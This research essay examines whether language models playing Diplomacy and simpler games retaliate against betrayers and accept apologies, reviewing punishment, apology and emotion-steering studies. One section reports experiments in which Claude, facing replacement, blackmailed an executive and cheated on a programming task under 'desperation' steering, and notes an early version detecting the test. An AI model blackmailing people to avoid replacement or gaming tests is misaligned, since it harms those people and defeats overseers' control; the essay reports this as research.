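The models punished far more than people did. For o3-mini, the odds of punishing were 11.7 times those for people. If people punished in 40% of cases, for example, o3-mini would punish in about 89%. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models mostly switched from accepting to punishing as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and the price affected them less.

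To compare what drove the decisions, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each one and estimated how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions.

| | People | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share due to how pleasant or unpleasant the observer felt | 20.8% | 43.2% | 40.9% |
| Correlation between pleasant feeling and punishing an unfair split | −0.19 | −0.73 | −0.62 |
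| Effect of the price (negative values discourage punishment) | −0.286 | −0.229 | −0.182 |

A higher price still made o3-mini and R1 punish less, though the effect was weaker than in people. It was weaker still in DeepSeek-V3, at −0.091. GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher, which calculation can't explain and anger barely can. It may have misinterpreted the price.

As punishment became more expensive, reported feelings mattered less to people's decisions but more to those of o3-mini and R1. So punishment persisted even when it was costly and could bring no later benefit. The commitment theory predicts that anger will have this effect, whereas an agent calculating opportunistically would not punish under those conditions.

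Losing points may have meant very little, though. The points had no value to the models, and even for people, 9 points were worth only 0.09 yuan, a little over one US cent. The models also had less reason to save points than a Diplomacy player has to save fleets, because losing points in one decision didn't make the next one harder.

Each simulated participant's prompt also gave it the age, gender and questionnaire scores of a real person, including a score for how strongly that person reacts to injustice. Removing these profiles made the models behave less like people, so some of what looks like a model's own reaction may come from the profile.

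Liu and colleagues argue that the reported feelings affected the decisions. When they removed the questions about feelings, the models punished less, and the questions affected three of the four models more than they affected people. Human participants also punished more after rating their feelings than after answering a math question on a similar grid. The team takes this as evidence that an intermediate emotional state, and not just patterns in the training text, drives the models' decisions.

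I find that step weak. Once a model has written that it feels very bad about a split, its prompt describes an angry observer, and in human writing angry observers tend to punish. The questions could therefore raise punishment whether or not the model had any emotional state before it answered. The scales also measured unpleasantness and intensity, which would be high for fear or disgust as well as anger.

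In the ultimatum game, the model itself receives the unfair offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness or disgust in models before showing them unfair offers, and most models then rejected more of them, as people do. According to the paper, these effects are well known and probably well represented in training data. A model could therefore reproduce the result because its training data described it.

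*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to take from the pot without contributing in a public goods game where models could punish or reward one another. If o3-mini and R1 do the same, they may be strict about fairness only in games where they have no share of the money being divided.

An experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to a betrayal between partners. Each player chooses an amount and earns a profit that depends on both choices. The researchers forced the opponent to raise its amount to 5.625 in round 6, and the model responded with 5.0. By the paper's profit formula, the model's most profitable response was (15 − 5.625) / 2, or about 4.7. Choosing 5.0 instead reduced the model's profit by only about 0.1 points and, if the same formula applies to the opponent, reduced the opponent's by about 1.8.

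The paper explains this as punishment driven by broken trust. However, 5.0 is also the amount each player would choose if both were simply competing, so the model may have gone back to ordinary competition rather than punishing its opponent. When the opponent cut its amount to 2.5 in round 7, the model immediately dropped to 3.75, although 6.25 would have earned it more in that round. Whatever its cause, the retaliation was closer to a passion than to a grudge in Hirshleifer's terms, because it ended as soon as the opponent's conduct changed.

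### Which tests have been run in Diplomacy?

None of these studies applies the tests of cost, horizon, persistence or target to language models playing Diplomacy. The table shows the available evidence instead.

| Test | Language models in Diplomacy | Simpler games |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost:** do they retaliate at a loss? | Not tested | Liu and colleagues found that models kept punishing as the price rose, but on behalf of strangers and with worthless points |
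| **Horizon:** does their behavior change when the future is short? | Not tested, although the prompts state the final year | Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating and GPT-4o-mini didn't; Chupilkin found that cooperation unraveled before a known end |
| **Persistence:** does hostility outlast its usefulness? | Not tested; the published ratings are averages | One model relented after a single round in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* |
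| **Target:** do they pursue the betrayer or the greatest threat? | Not tested | Not tested; most of these games offer only one player to punish |

The results on time horizons are also mostly about cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros show that Gemini stops cooperating when the game is likely to end soon. They don't show that it would also stop punishing at a loss to itself, because punishing in their game doesn't lower the punisher's score in the round when it happens.

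Diplomacy is better suited than any of these games to testing whom a model retaliates against, because it has seven players and the betrayer need not be the most dangerous one. An experiment could replay a turn based on the earlier example, with Germany close to winning and France weakened, and vary only whether France had broken a promise to England. If England sent its fleets against France more often after a broken promise, and lost ground to Germany by doing so, the experiment would show both that the betrayal affected England's choice of target and that England retaliated at its own expense. Setting the same turn in the game's last year would also test whether England retaliates when little of the game remains, provided the prompt gave England some reason to care about the centers it would lose.

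## Can an agent that broke its word win back trust?

An apology in Diplomacy doesn't bind the player who makes it, so a victim that thinks only of its own position should give it little weight. According to Zijlstra, people who played CICERO often accepted its excuses anyway. It is less clear whether language models accept apologies from one another, because the only experiment on this in Diplomacy measured the listeners' opinions and not their moves.

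### An apology to six enemies

Duffy and colleagues set up a position in Spring 1920 in which all six other players rated Turkey an enemy. (The paper's appendix names France instead.) The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve those ratings, and its prompt told it to use one of five methods: reason, an appeal to fairness, an appeal to empathy, a lie or a sincere apology. Mistral-Small played the other six players. The team ran 20 trials of each method, then repeated the experiment with other models as Turkey.

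An attempt counted as a success if the listener's rating moved up from "Enemy" at all, even to "Unfriendly". Apologies and lies succeeded much more often than the other three methods, which hardly worked, but the reported success rate for lies was still only 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 were the most persuasive writers, while GPT-4.1-mini barely moved the ratings with any of these methods.

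Duffy and colleagues suggest that Mistral-Small may be easier to sway with "authentic displays of regret" than with argument. But Turkey's prompt mentions no betrayal for it to regret, and describes the other powers as having been "fixated on your destruction for the entire game", which makes Turkey sound more like the victim. A model that has to apologize sincerely must then either invent an offense or apologize for nothing specific. Some of the apologies may therefore have been made up, much like the lies.

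The listeners had to overcome a label rather than harm done to them. England's model may be more likely to upgrade a player listed in its notes as an enemy than one recorded there as having taken Belgium after promising not to.

The weak results for reason, fairness and empathy provide a rough baseline, since they show that Mistral-Small didn't upgrade Turkey just because a friendly message arrived. The team recorded ratings after the negotiation phase but did not report the orders that followed, so a listener could have upgraded Turkey to "Unfriendly" and still attacked it that same Spring.

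### From an apology to the next move

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, did record the next move, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, each paired with a copy of itself. Points were penalties, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

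Each record followed the same sequence:

1. The researchers told both agents how the last round had ended. The agents had not actually played it.
2. Each agent decided whether to apologize, wrote up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust.
3. Both agents saw each other's decisions, messages and reasons.
4. Each agent chose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate in the next round. The record ended there.

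The study has 8,640 of these records. In 480, the agents knew only about the last round. In another 7,680, the researchers also described the round before it and said who had apologized then. In the remaining 480, an agent could add compensation to its apology.

The case closest to a betrayal is one agent defecting against a partner that cooperated. The table shows how often the offender (the agent that defected) and the victim (its partner) each cooperated after the offender apologized without compensation.

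| Model | Offender cooperates next | Victim cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always behaved well after apologizing, but many of their victims defected anyway. When this happens, the victim takes no penalty and the offender takes a penalty of 10, the reverse of the previous round. The victim may be getting even, protecting itself from a second defection or just taking the better score. We can't tell from these figures which motive applies, because defecting is the best single move for all three.

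After a round in which both had defected, the same two models apologized to each other and then cooperated almost every time, so apologies alone were enough when neither side had come out ahead.

It is hard to know how much the apologies themselves achieved, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized after almost every defection, leaving too few defections without an apology for comparison. For Claude, where a comparison is possible, victims cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one, while offenders cooperated 73% and 41% of the time, respectively.

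But Claude chose when to apologize, and its choice depended heavily on the history in the prompt. A Claude offender apologized about 70% of the time if both agents had apologized after the previous round, and 23% of the time if only the offender had. Both copies of Claude knew about that history, so a friendly past could have made the offender more likely to apologize and the victim more likely to cooperate, even if the victim ignored the apology. The difference in apology rates suggests that Claude treats apologies as something partners exchange, and mostly stops offering them when it gets none back.

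### Apologizing and then defecting

Mistral apologized almost every time it had been the victim, but then cooperated only about 20% of the time. In all 30 records of this kind without an earlier history, both copies apologized and both defected. Of the 480 with a history, 103 ended in mutual cooperation, and in nearly all of those the round before the exploitation had been cooperative.

In the compensation experiment, a Mistral offender and a Mistral victim could both send the sentence "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." When both sides apologize whatever happened, the reader can't use the apology to predict who will cooperate. The reasons the models picked were no better for predicting cooperation. When offenders picked repairing trust as their reason, Claude and its partner both cooperated in about 74% of cases, and Mistral and its partner in about 23%.

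A Diplomacy player who received such an apology and then an attack would call the apology a lie. In some of these records, though, the model seems to have misread the game. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". When Mistral was the victim in the compensation experiment, it urged both players to choose Option A in future, then chose it in all 30 records. Claude sometimes made the same mistake. One Claude offender wrote that it had chosen Option A "to balance things out" and proposed that both sides now cooperate by choosing Option A. Both did, and both were worse off than if they had chosen Option B. They kept to the proposal but mistook defection for cooperation, much as a Diplomacy model can break a promise of support by writing the order incorrectly.

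One version of the game may have made this worse. In the "harsh" version, mutual cooperation gave each player a penalty of 5, which is also the average penalty for two players who take turns exploiting each other (0 and 10). The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is usually defined so that mutual cooperation is better than taking turns. With these penalties, a victim that defects against a cooperating offender evens the score without raising the pair's total penalty, so it isn't clearly refusing to make peace. Claude apologized after mutual cooperation only in this version, and in the compensation experiment it cooperated much less often after apologizing in this version than in the other two.

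### Why an apology may need to cost something

A victim has reason to believe an apology only if agents that mean to offend again are less likely to make it. Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018), in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, explain how requiring a sacrifice can have this effect. Suppose two people have each stolen a cupcake, and apologizing would take the same sacrifice from each. A thief who plans to behave from now on would gain years of good relations with the baker from one apology, while a thief who plans to steal again tomorrow would gain only a day before owing another. The sacrifice can therefore be worth making for the first thief but not for the second.

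*Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models this with evolving strategies, where players tend to copy whoever is scoring well. One strategy begins by proposing an agreement to cooperate throughout the game. It defects only by accident, pays its partner compensation when it does, and ends the relationship if its partner defects without paying. Its rivals include fakers that sign the agreement, defect in every round and apologize every time.

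In this model, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so two honest players each earn 1 point per round. A faker gains 2 points from a cooperating partner, then gives back the points an apology requires. The per-round results below leave out accidents and the points spent arranging the agreement.

| Price of an apology | Faker earns | Faker's partner earns | Each of two honest players earns |
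|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Faking does better than honesty as long as an apology costs less than 1, the amount the faker saves by not cooperating. The paper's formula, which also includes accidents and the cost of the agreement, gives a threshold of about 1.08.

The team mostly used a deduction of 2 points, in games that averaged ten rounds and had accidents in 5% of moves. A faker would lose about 20 points in such a game, while an honest player would slip about once every two games and so lose about 1 point per game on average.

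The price of apologizing was not enough without the agreement, which also fined players who defected and refused to apologize. With the agreement and its fine in place, the population spent 75% of its time playing the apologizing strategy. When the team removed them, the population spent only 23% of its time on a strategy that apologized in the same way, and 48% on defecting and never apologizing.

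In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015), Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues let players continue after an agreement had broken down. When apologies weren't available, the most successful players cooperated until the agreement was broken, then took revenge by defecting for the rest of the game. This is close to how DeepMind's agents treat a player that violates a contract.

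Adding apologies produced even more cooperation, but only when the apologizer had to give up the right number of points. Apologies worked best when this number was higher than the 1 point a player gave up by cooperating and lower than the 4-point penalty for breaking the agreement. At around 7 points, revenge became the better strategy again. Below 1 point, fakers took over, and accepting apologies led to less cooperation than taking revenge and never forgiving.

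*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) concludes that apologies of this kind can work only if they require the apologizer to give something up, are hard to fake, or both. Rosenstock and O'Connor connect the hard-to-fake kind with Frank's account of guilt, but point out that people can fake guilt to some extent because, unlike some other emotions, it has no fixed facial expression. Agents that exchange only text don't have this safeguard, so if these evolutionary models are a good guide, a betrayer in AI Diplomacy would have to give something up for its apology to work.

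Evolutionary models of apology and forgiveness may not be a good guide to how language models respond. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues assume that players forgive only after an apology, then work out which strategies would spread through competition. But nobody selected GPT-5.5 or Claude for following those strategies.

### Who paid, and did it work?

In the last 480 records, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an agent that apologized take over some of its partner's penalty points. No model took any points after a round in which it had cooperated. After exploiting a partner, the four models behaved very differently from one another.

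| Model | Offenders that paid | Average payment | Paying offender cooperates next | Its victim cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 3.3% |

The best evidence that payment matters comes from Gemini. All eight victims that received a payment cooperated, compared with 4 of the 22 that received an apology alone. If payment made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 12,000 tries. The offenders chose whether to pay, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the victims knew nothing about the offenders except what they sent, so the main other explanations are that offenders who paid also wrote more convincing messages, or that offenders paid more often in versions of the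 game where victims were more willing to cooperate.

Paying did not make Gemini's offenders more reliable, since the 22 that paid nothing also cooperated every time. The victims could not know this, and may have taken payment as a sign of good intentions. They may also have wanted compensation that made the points equal. A payment of 5 leaves both sides with 5 points, and one Gemini offender wrote that it was "sharing the penalty equally". To separate these explanations, researchers could have some offenders add the same number of points to their own penalty without reducing the victim's. Victims should accept this if they are looking for evidence of good intentions, but not if they want compensation.

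Payment did not help Claude. Both sides cooperated in 3 of the 14 records in which the offender paid and in 9 of the 16 in which it only apologized. The samples are small, so the gap could be luck, and confusion about the options played a part here too. One Claude offender paid 2 points and urged both players to choose Option A so that "we both do better", and then both defected.

Mistral paid every time and then defected in 12 of 30 records, so a victim couldn't use its payments to tell which offenders had reformed. Only one victim cooperated. Mistral was also the only model to pay after both sides had defected. It paid 2 points on average, and both sides went on to cooperate in 8 of those 30 records. Its partner was another copy of Mistral in the same position, which probably paid as well. Equal payments cancel out, so the apologies may have left neither side with fewer points.

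According to the evolutionary models, a payment should at least cancel what the offender gained by defecting. That gain was 2 points in two versions of the game and 5 in the harsh one. The average payments were above 2 points, but none was above 5. The points were also worth nothing to the AI models, as in Liu and colleagues' study of punishment, and the experiment ended before a lower score could hurt any of them.

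The offenders probably look more trustworthy than real betrayers would, because their past betrayals were stipulated and not chosen. GPT-5.5 may have cooperated after nearly every apology because it would rarely have exploited its partner in the first place. In Diplomacy, the agents that need to apologize chose to attack, and whatever led them to do it once may lead them to do it again.

Pairing each model with its own copy also limits how far the results apply to a game with seven different models. In the compensation experiment, exploited copies of Mistral defected in 59 of 60 records, and exploited copies of GPT-5.5 in 2 of 60. Winning back trust may therefore depend more on which model was betrayed than on how good the apology is. An offender might pay Mistral what GPT-5.5 usually pays and get nothing for it, or pay GPT-5.5 nothing and still be forgiven.

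### What would a test in Diplomacy need?

A test of trust repair should start from a real betrayal. Records of finished games must contain many turns on which one player promised peace and then attacked. Suppose France has taken Belgium from England this way, and England still has enough units to fight back or be a useful ally. Researchers could use Duffy and colleagues' replay method to restart the game on the next turn, with France's messages and orders fixed in one of several ways.

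| What France does next | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Sends no message and stays in Belgium | How much England cooperates without any attempt at repair |
| Apologizes and stays in Belgium | The effect of words alone |
| Leaves Belgium without apologizing | The effect of compensation alone |
| Apologizes and leaves Belgium | Whether words add anything to compensation |
| Apologizes and pulls back a different army, but keeps Belgium | Whether England wants safety or compensation |

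The researchers would have to assign these versions at random to get the causal estimate that Ufeoshi and colleagues could not. They would also need to make sure that England's notes record the broken promise. More replays, in which France had made the same attack without promising anything, would show whether the broken promise itself makes repair harder.

Compensation is slower in Diplomacy than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because to return Belgium, France has to leave it and England has to occupy it at the end of a Fall turn. An offer to return Belgium is another promise France could break, so England would have to trust France a little before receiving anything. The replays should therefore fix France's orders until Belgium has changed hands.

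England's orders should be the main measure of trust, with its ratings as a supplement. Supporting a French unit or moving its own units away from the French border would suggest that England trusts France again. Not attacking France is a weaker sign, because England may be busy elsewhere. England should also have another possible partner, so that it isn't forced to work with France.

The cost shouldn't be an obstacle. Duffy and colleagues report that 120 replays of a single turn cost less than $10, although stronger models would cost more. With 120 replays of each version, researchers could estimate the difference between two versions to within about 13 percentage points. They would need to follow each replay for several turns, letting France's model take over once the fixed orders ran out. The replays should continue until England has left itself open and France could profit from attacking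 again, because France can easily honor its apology when it has nothing to gain by attacking.

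## Do the models' diaries or internal states show anything like anger?

Kimi-K2, playing France, broke its bargain with Italy in 1908. In the diary entry that Duffy and colleagues quote, it gave only positional reasons for the attack and did not mention the bargain or that Italy had kept it.

That entry reveals little about anger, because Italy had done nothing to provoke any. An entry in which a victim gave a betrayal as the reason for its next orders would be more useful, but Duffy and colleagues quote none. The closest they come is Kimi-K2's farewell message as Turkey, in which it accuses Italy of betrayal, perhaps only to get other powers to attack Italy.

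Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, searched game records more systematically. They trained a large Qwen3 model to play full-press Diplomacy and gave it tools for writing and rereading a diary. They ran automated searches over 900 records for behaviors that changed during training. Two that changed were dividing the map into spheres of influence and asking questions to gather intelligence. None of the 14 behaviors in their main results table involves resentment or revenge. However, the searches would have missed resentment that stayed at a steady level throughout training, and the games ended after ten phases, which left little time for a long grudge.

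### Why a diary entry can't settle the motive

The harness prompts the models for strategy. It shows the diary to the model under the label "Your inner thoughts and plans", but none of the published prompts includes a question about how the model feels. An angry player answering the same prompts might therefore write something much like what Kimi-K2 wrote.

A resentful entry would also be ambiguous, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of betrayed people swearing revenge, and a model can reproduce such language without it affecting its orders. DeepSeek's R1 threatened to burn a fleet at the start of a game, before anyone had wronged it. Yan and colleagues found that their model sometimes took on the persona of Napoleon and used royal titles, and that this habit also changed over training. Their reward depended mainly on supply centers, with small adjustments for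 messages and faulty commands, and gave no credit for adopting a persona.

The tone of a model's writing may also depend on the game. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports that language models playing board games such as chess mostly expressed peaceful, happy or excited emotions. Chess has no allies to betray, so the result doesn't show how the same models would write after a betrayal in Diplomacy.

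A stated reason can also leave out what caused the behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic strengthened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of desperation, and the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In the example they describe, its written reasoning remained methodical and showed no emotion.

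The researchers imposed the desperation from outside, so a state that arose naturally might leave more of a trace. But the experiment shows that a calm, strategic explanation doesn't rule out an emotional influence on a model's behavior.

### How the researchers found and altered emotions in Claude

A language model internally represents each piece of text it reads or writes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to 171 emotion words, including "angry", "resentful" and "vengeful".

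They first had Claude write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, without naming it. There were 100 topics and 12 stories per topic for each emotion. They then averaged Claude's activations over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

emotion vector = average for that emotion − average for all emotions

Finally, the researchers removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. Each resulting vector is a direction in Claude's activations, and they can measure how far the activations have moved in that direction at any word.

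The emotion vectors respond to meaning, not just emotional words. The anger vector activated when Claude considered a request to keep young, low-income players spending on a gambling-like game. Messages about betrayal activated a mixture of emotion vectors, so a betrayed Diplomacy player might not show only anger.

The team tested whether the vectors affect behavior by adding or subtracting them while Claude was working, a technique called steering. A strength of 0.05 means a change equal to 5% of the activations' usual size. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge, Kyle, was having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than was possible without cheating.

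| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Less desperation | 0% | 0% |
| More calm | 0% | 0% |
| Less calm | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone. They also come from a single invented scenario, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how often Claude would blackmail someone in other situations.

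Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail became more common as the team added anger, up to a strength of about 0.025, then less common. At 0.1, Claude wrote "Let him BURN" and told the entire company about the affair.

In Schelling's terms, the angriest version of Claude gave up its threat. Kyle would have had a reason to back down only while Claude was keeping his secret. Revealing it to everyone hurt him but gave Claude no power over him. Frank's theory depends on anger making a player carry out a threat that the other side has ignored. Anger can't deter anyone if it makes the player strike before issuing the threat.

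Steering also changed what Claude said it would prefer to do. The team had it choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "hostile" vector while Claude read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average. By the standard Elo formula, a drop of that size would reduce Claude's chance of choosing an activity over an equally rated one from 50% to about 15%. If reading about a betrayer activated the same vector, Claude might find cooperating with that player less attractive, even when it would benefit from doing so. However, these were only stated preferences, and Claude had no points or supply centers at stake.

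Anthropic's training may have made Claude less likely to hold a grudge. The finished Claude showed less activity on the "spiteful" and "obstinate" vectors just before replying, and more on "brooding" and "gloomy", than the version that had learned only to predict text. This fits Claude Opus 4's peaceful reputation from Every's games, but Opus 4 is a different model, and the team measured these changes in conversations with users.

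### Making models angry in strategic games

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, used steering in situations closer to Diplomacy. They took episodes from no-press games that resembled standard problems in game theory, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ultimatum game, and had another model rewrite them as short stories ending in a choice. More than 7,600 of their scenarios were made this way. They then steered 23 small models toward anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise, using vectors based on people's descriptions of emotional events.

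The team measured how far each choice moved, as a share of the possible range, and how far it moved in the direction that research on people predicts. They also steered the models with random vectors for comparison. The results below are averages over all six emotions and all the games, for models that reasoned in writing before choosing.

| Model | Size of shift, emotion | Size of shift, random vector | Shift in human direction, emotion | Shift in human direction, random vector |
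|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 39.3% | 40.1% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 37.6% | 38.4% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 23.9% | 24.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 24.6% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Random vectors moved the models' choices about as far as emotion vectors did, so the size of the shift is not evidence of emotional influence. Small models may choose erratically when something disturbs their activations. The direction of the shift is more informative. In Llama and Qwen2.5, emotion vectors shifted choices modestly toward what people would do, while random vectors produced almost no shift in that direction. Gemma did not show this pattern.

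It is also uncertain how well the anger vector induced anger. Lin and colleagues checked by steering Qwen2.5 models at one layer (one stage of the model's processing) at a time and asking them to pick a label for their current emotion. Even at the strongest setting, "anger" ranked above the other emotions at only 29 of 88 layers.

In 18 of the 23 models, choices shifted more when the model reasoned in writing first. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives an emotional bias more chances to build up. But according to their figures, reasoning also enlarged the effect of random vectors in 19 of the 23 models, so it seems to amplify disturbances in general. The Diplomacy harness prompts models to reason before they write their orders, which could have the same effect there.

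The models' reasoning did contain some clues. The team trained a simple program on the words in it to flag choices that emotion had probably swayed, and the program scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A diary is therefore some evidence of motive, though weak. When the models reconsidered the flagged choices, the average shift fell by only 4% to 9% in the five models tested.

The anger in this study also had no target, because it came from descriptions of unrelated events. The episodes came from games without messages, so no player could break an explicit promise. In a test of resentment, the provocation would have to come from the game itself. Researchers could replay a turn that followed a real betrayal, measure the "angry" and "vengeful" vectors as the victim read its notes, then suppress those vectors and leave the notes unchanged. If the victim stopped attacking its betrayer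 but otherwise played as well as before, the vectors would probably have contributed to the retaliation.

### Could a state like this work as a commitment device?

Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions", which are patterns of behavior that resemble an emotional person's and are partly caused by these internal representations. They leave open whether Claude feels anything. Anger of this kind could still commit an agent to carrying out a threat, but it would have to last from the betrayal to the retaliation, persist even if the betrayer offered something better, and be visible to other players beforehand.

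The evidence for a lasting emotional state is weak. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words that Claude is reading or about to write. The team also looked for a signal that stayed active while a character was in a certain mood, even if the character was hiding it or discussing something else. They trained a program that identified such moods well above chance in test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded mostly to passages with little emotional content. They don't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed.

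Claude can still keep an emotional reaction consistent by looking back at earlier text and activating the same representation again. In Diplomacy, though, each step starts from a new prompt. England's model might react angrily to France's excuse for taking Belgium, but that reaction can affect its orders only if the next prompt contains something that triggers it again, such as a diary entry about the broken promise. How long the anger lasts may therefore depend as much on what the model wrote down as on the model itself.

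The design of *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) could help to test this. The experiment induces anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness in a model, then has it play 100 rounds of a gambling game in the same conversation. Running the same game with a new prompt each round could show how much of any effect depended on the model still having the emotional text in its context.

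Steering experiments can't show whether anger would persist after a better offer, because the researchers keep adding the vector throughout. Results without steering suggest that it might not. In one blackmail transcript, activity on the "desperate" vector fell when Claude answered an email praising its work. In the gambling example, the anger vector became much less active once Claude refused the request and asked whether it could help with something else. This looks like a passion in Hirshleifer's sense, which responds to the latest events. If France offered to return Belgium, that offer would be among the newest text in England's prompt, and England's anger might fade just when its threat of revenge depended on that anger.

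The self-renewing "Enemy" rating described earlier could keep England hostile even if nothing like anger recurred. But the model writes new ratings each turn, so it can drop the label when France makes a good offer.

Other players can't see any of these states, and the programming example shows that a strong one can be invisible in the text, so they would have to judge England by its orders. If England visibly gave up centers to punish a betrayer, it could earn a reputation for revenge, but only for that game. Even if the same model reacted to betrayal the same way every time, its next opponents would have no record of it.
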